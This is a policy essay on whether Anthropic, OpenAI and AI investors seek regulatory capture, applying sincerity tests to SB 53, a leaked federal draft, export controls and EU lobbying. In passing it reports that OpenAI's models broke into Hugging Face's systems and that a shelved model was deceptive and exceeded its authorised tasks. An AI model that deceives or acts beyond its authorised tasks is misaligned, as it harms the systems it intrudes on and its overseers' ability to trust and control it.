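
This does not fit well with what Anthropic said when the draft leaked. A spokesperson then told Politico that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Amodei also maintained that the company had always lobbied for exactly what it published. But in June he had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should authorise and inspect any private evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with letting them certify themselves. Carelessness could explain the difference, though it happened to favour the company.

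Anthropic has a better defence of the role it gave to courts. Techdirt reported that in June the Trump administration had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's new models, and that the company shut down access to both. A company with that experience might want a judge involved for reasons unrelated to competitors. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal lobbying, argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino and replies that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government must be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards.

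In December Amodei added that an agency with unlimited discretion never has to develop a rigorous procedure, so it may end up more lenient than one that has to justify itself in court. He may well be right, but this does not explain why the model should stay available until the court decides. A law could let the department stop a model at once and require it to defend the order before a judge within ten days, which would keep the discipline Amodei values. Anthropic's stated reason would look genuine if it accepted such a clause, while opposition would be better explained by its business interests.

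### What might explain the companies' behaviour

Sacks's charge of fear-mongering is partly reasonable, because developers know far more about their models than officials do, and a frightened legislator may not ask whether a cheaper rule would work. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, adds a financial motive, arguing that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extraordinarily fast. To prove the charge, though, an accuser would have to show that Anthropic exaggerates the risks. That became harder in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Amodei used the incident to argue for a slowdown, but it was a real incident at a rival company, and OpenAI disclosed it.

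Sacks also argues that, whatever anyone's motives, frontier AI is too powerful to centralise and regulation will centralise it. Fixed compliance costs support his argument because they are a larger burden for smaller companies. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, so it would take in $30 million, enough to cover a compliance cost of that size, in about four hours. A competitor with annual revenue of $600 million would need 18 days. Carpenter's model of drug approval also suggests that even an honest testing agency might approve AI models faster when it already knows the developer.

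Kahn replies that San Francisco regulates its sandwich shops more than the US government regulates AI companies, yet the city still has over 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is not very reassuring, because almost anyone can raise the money for a sandwich shop. The aircraft and drug industries are closer comparisons for frontier AI, and few companies make large aircraft. An unintended advantage for large companies is not capture, but it is a drawback that legislators should weigh against the danger.

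The American Prospect has raised a different suspicion, that a slowdown would relieve companies of ruinous spending. Suppose two developers each spend $50 billion a year on computing power to keep up with each other. If both cut this by a fifth, each saves $10 billion and neither falls behind, but if only one does, it may lose its customers. Both would therefore welcome a government-enforced limit, especially since competition law makes it risky to agree on one themselves. Amodei did write that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

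The details of his plan fit this theory badly. It would not halt training or limit how many chips a company buys, which is where much of the money goes. Delay is also expensive. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. A company that mainly wanted to save money would more naturally ask for a cap on computing power.

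Other critics worry that companies use the language of safety to weaken regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that technical safety measures such as evaluations and alignment techniques can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal legislation gives their argument some support. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the proposal explained in far more detail how federal law would override state law than how anyone would measure risk. If Congress enacted such a proposal quickly, it would override state laws at once, before the federal system meant to replace them had been built.

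Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* that AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to capture. There are good reasons to think so, since the dangers are mostly in the future and few people outside the companies can assess them. Capture could happen under the leaked draft, for example, because it let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for four more years would still have $20 million at stake. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects such evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits.

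The companies may mean what they say. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged after years of covering companies that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also reports an objection by Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are worried but thinks their worry helps the company by making it look responsible to build dangerous technology. This criticism of Anthropic's conduct could be right even if every employee is honest.

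Some people who distrust the companies still favor regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks it foolish to say that AI needs no rules, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them.

### Does any of it meet the definition?

The charge over SB 53 fails Carpenter and Moss's requirement of a shift in policy away from the public interest. There is plenty of evidence that Anthropic acted, since it publicly supported the bill and Amodei says its draft contributed to the text. But by his account Anthropic wanted a stronger bill, which would have cost it more, and the law exempts small developers from its heaviest duties. The influence that favoured the industry came from the other large companies, whose opposition forced the sponsor to weaken the bill. Amodei is not a neutral witness, but anyone could check his account by comparing the drafts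 and working out which company each change was meant to satisfy.

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe comes closer to regulatory capture. The European Parliament dropped earlier wording that would have treated general-purpose systems as high-risk, and gave their developers a shorter list of duties. Policy therefore moved in the direction OpenAI had asked for. But other technology companies wanted the same change, and some officials may have agreed that risk depends on how people use a system. It is also unclear whether the public lost, because the original wording might have burdened many harmless uses.

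The leaked draft changed no policy, so it was attempted capture at most. Whether it was even that depends on what it is compared with. Some of its provisions would have been an improvement on having no federal law, but it mostly favoured developers compared with the FRONTIER Act or the state laws it would have replaced. The company also had a public-interest argument for overriding state laws, since Cimino said that some members of Congress would not vote for a safety bill that left those laws in place.

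Anyone who applies the definition to Anthropic should also apply it to the investors who resist regulation. The moratorium on state laws also failed, but these investors have had more success elsewhere. President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, two prominent venture capitalists, cited Biden's technology policies when they backed Trump in 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office and put Sacks, another investor, in charge of AI policy.

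So policy shifted towards these investors' interest after they had openly campaigned for it. An accuser would still have to show that Trump would have kept his predecessor's order without their support, which seems doubtful, and explain what good the reports were doing. The case is incomplete, but its evidence of a policy shift is stronger than that in the case against Anthropic over SB 53.

### The seven tests

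In this table a pass is again evidence of sincerity. The last column covers Sacks, Andreessen, Horowitz and others who share their position, so it is rougher than the other two.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Investors who resist rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief predates the interest | Passed on the danger, unclear on the rules | Passed | Unclear |
| Rule binds its proponent more than its rivals | Passed for SB 53, failed for export controls | Unclear | Failed |
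| Accepts a substitute without the moat | Mostly passed | Unclear | Mostly failed |
| Public and private positions match | Partly | Failed in 2023 | Unclear |
| Position survives a change of interest | Unclear | Failed | Probably failed |
| People with no stake agree | Passed on the danger, partly on the rules | Passed on the danger, partly on the rules | Partly |
| Bears costs unilaterally | Partly | Partly | Unclear |

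Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, long before Anthropic existed. Altman wrote on his blog in early 2015, before the founding of OpenAI, that governments should regulate the development of superhuman AI. Neither man can have invented his concern to protect a company that did not yet exist. But these early records concern the danger of AI and the general idea of regulation, so they are weak evidence of either man's motives on a specific question, such as whether a court should have to approve an order to block a model.

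On the second test, critics have concentrated on safety laws and mostly ignored a policy that would help Anthropic more. In both essays Amodei wants the United States to restrict China's supply of advanced chips, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that the second essay supports for this purpose. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's at much lower prices. Export controls raise those companies' costs and impose almost none on Anthropic. The national security case for the controls is serious, and people with nothing to gain from them also make it. Still, this proposal would look much worse than SB 53 if we judged it only by who pays for it.

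Anthropic does better on substitutes. Sacks said that state regulation was damaging start-ups. The obvious remedy is to exempt them, and SB 53 largely does. Amodei told Baker that many of the rules Anthropic supports have such exemptions, and Lawfare had earlier noted that he often said rules should spare smaller companies. In November he wrote that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Under that approach, Anthropic would give up a legal shield that only large developers can easily afford.

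The investors have been less willing to accept a substitute. If harm to start-ups were their whole objection, SB 53 should have satisfied most of it, yet the attacks on Anthropic continued. They also have arguments about conflicting state laws, delays and China, and other state bills may have weaker exemptions. An investigator could ask Sacks whether he would support a single federal law that applied only to the five largest developers. If he would not, something other than concern for start-ups drives his opposition.

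OpenAI did not hold its position when its interests changed. In 2023, when it was the clear leader, Altman called for licensing. By 2025 it had strong competitors, and he described something similar as a disaster. The politics had also changed, since Trump had replaced a president who favoured AI regulation, and Altman may have learned that licensing would work badly. But no new evidence had shown that AI was safe. By September 2026 he was supporting a slowdown.

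Anthropic's record is harder to judge by this test, because the evidence of danger and the company's commercial position changed together, much as they did for DuPont. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. In September 2026 he wanted a slowdown. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by then Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

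The proposed waiting period would slow every company down but preserve the leader's advantage, as long as all of them had to wait. Suppose Anthropic builds a much stronger model four months before its closest rival. Without a rule, only Anthropic's researchers can use such a model during those four months. If both companies must wait three months, Anthropic can start using its model in month three and the rival in month seven, so Anthropic still has four months alone. But if the rival could avoid the wait, for instance by improving its models in steps too small to count as "much stronger", Anthropic would lose most of its lead. An investigator should therefore watch how Anthropic wants Congress to define what triggers the wait.

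The result of the sixth test is mixed. Many independent scientists share the companies' concern about advanced AI. There is much less agreement on the rules themselves, and the people who objected most to Anthropic's draft were safety advocates who thought it too weak. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside the company, though Mowshowitz strongly agreed with the parts on state laws and liability.

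### What the companies gave up

OpenAI has recently made some real sacrifices despite being in a close race. After the Hugging Face incident it stopped parts of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August some of its largest training runs were still on hold, according to Kahn. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had done badly in alignment tests.

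OpenAI also had commercial reasons for both decisions. After its models had broken into another company's systems, carrying on as normal would have risked lawsuits and perhaps government action. The shelved model was reportedly deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, so business customers would not have wanted it. The delay was also short, as a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The two decisions are fairly good evidence that OpenAI takes some risks seriously. They are much weaker evidence of why it supports particular laws, because a company can be careful with its own models and still lobby for a rule that hurts its rivals.

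Anthropic has let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, place six METR staff inside the company. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, explains that METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand that METR remove certain kinds of information, and it decides what falls under them, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. An insincere company would risk a lot by agreeing to this, since one damaging report could undo years of publicity. The arrangement will be stronger evidence of sincerity if it survives such a report.

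Amodei also claims that parts of the government have treated Anthropic with hostility because it supports regulation, and that an investor once made extreme threats to get the company to oppose SB 1047. The first claim is consistent with the public record, but the only evidence for the second is his own account, which does not name the investor.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to unilaterally stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards were not good enough. Breaking the promise seems to have done the company little harm, since it went on to have an extremely successful year. A respectable argument for the change is that one company's pause achieves little while its competitors carry on. The same argument supports Amodei's later call for everyone to slow down together, but Anthropic could have considered it before making the promise. People who trusted the company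 because of that promise have good reason to give less weight to its next one.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November is weak evidence of its motives, and critics make too much of it. The listing gave the company money to compete and gave its employees shares they could sell, so the company and its employees now have more to lose from a strict law. But a sincere company that believed it had to stay at the frontier would also want the money. The listing's effect on Anthropic's future incentives matters more, because managers who want to slow down will now have to explain the decision to shareholders.

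### The accusers' own investments

Sacks has interests of his own. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that his financial disclosures listed 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied having a conflict of interest, and government ethics officials had allowed him to keep many of his holdings. Andreessen says he speaks for "little tech", but Techdirt notes that he has sat on Meta's board for years. Baker also invests in technology companies for a living.

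These interests do not make their arguments wrong. An investor in hundreds of small companies has good reason to notice rules that would put them out of business, just as an AI developer has good reason to notice dangers in its own models. But the investor also profits when those companies avoid the costs of a sound rule. Sacks's position therefore suits his own interests, which is the same weakness he finds in Anthropic's.

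According to Techdirt, investors who had warned that Biden would shut down powerful AI models cheered when the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's in June 2026. They may sincerely distinguish export controls from domestic licensing. But their reaction casts doubt on whether they opposed government power over AI on principle, because the restriction was a much more drastic use of that power than SB 53 and hurt a competitor of many companies they had invested in.

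Safety advocates have interests too, and some depend on money from Anthropic or its staff. Even so, several of them attacked the leaked draft, so at least on this occasion Anthropic's money did not keep its allies silent. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim links to criticism by Alex Bores, although a political network that Anthropic helped to fund had backed his campaign for Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company soon promised to revise the draft.

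### What is known so far

| Charge | Shown | Plausible | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sought licences to shut out rivals | Altman asked for licences while OpenAI led the market | Licences would have protected its lead | Whether that was the reason |
| OpenAI weakened the EU's AI Act | It lobbied for lighter duties, and the text changed in that direction | Its lobbying contributed | How much it contributed, and whether the public lost |
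| Anthropic wants a moat | It helped to write state laws and supports mandatory testing and export controls | Testing would burden followers, and export controls would burden Chinese rivals | Whether it would support either without that benefit |
| Anthropic tried to weaken regulation | It privately circulated a bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act | Fear of the government and commercial interest both shaped the text | What its lobbyists told lawmakers in private |
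| Investors captured federal AI policy | They backed Trump, who revoked Biden's order and appointed one of them | Their support affected what he did next | Whether he would have done the same anyway, and what the public lost |

Some of the unknowns may soon be resolved. Amodei has publicly committed Anthropic to a federal law that mainly sets a minimum and leaves states free to be stricter, and he expects to be deeply involved in the bills of the coming months. In the December post that 凤凰网 translated, he wrote that people would soon see whether Anthropic supports what it said it would support. The most useful evidence will be how Anthropic's lobbyists respond when a committee offers to drop one of the five elements, or to override state laws, in return for votes.
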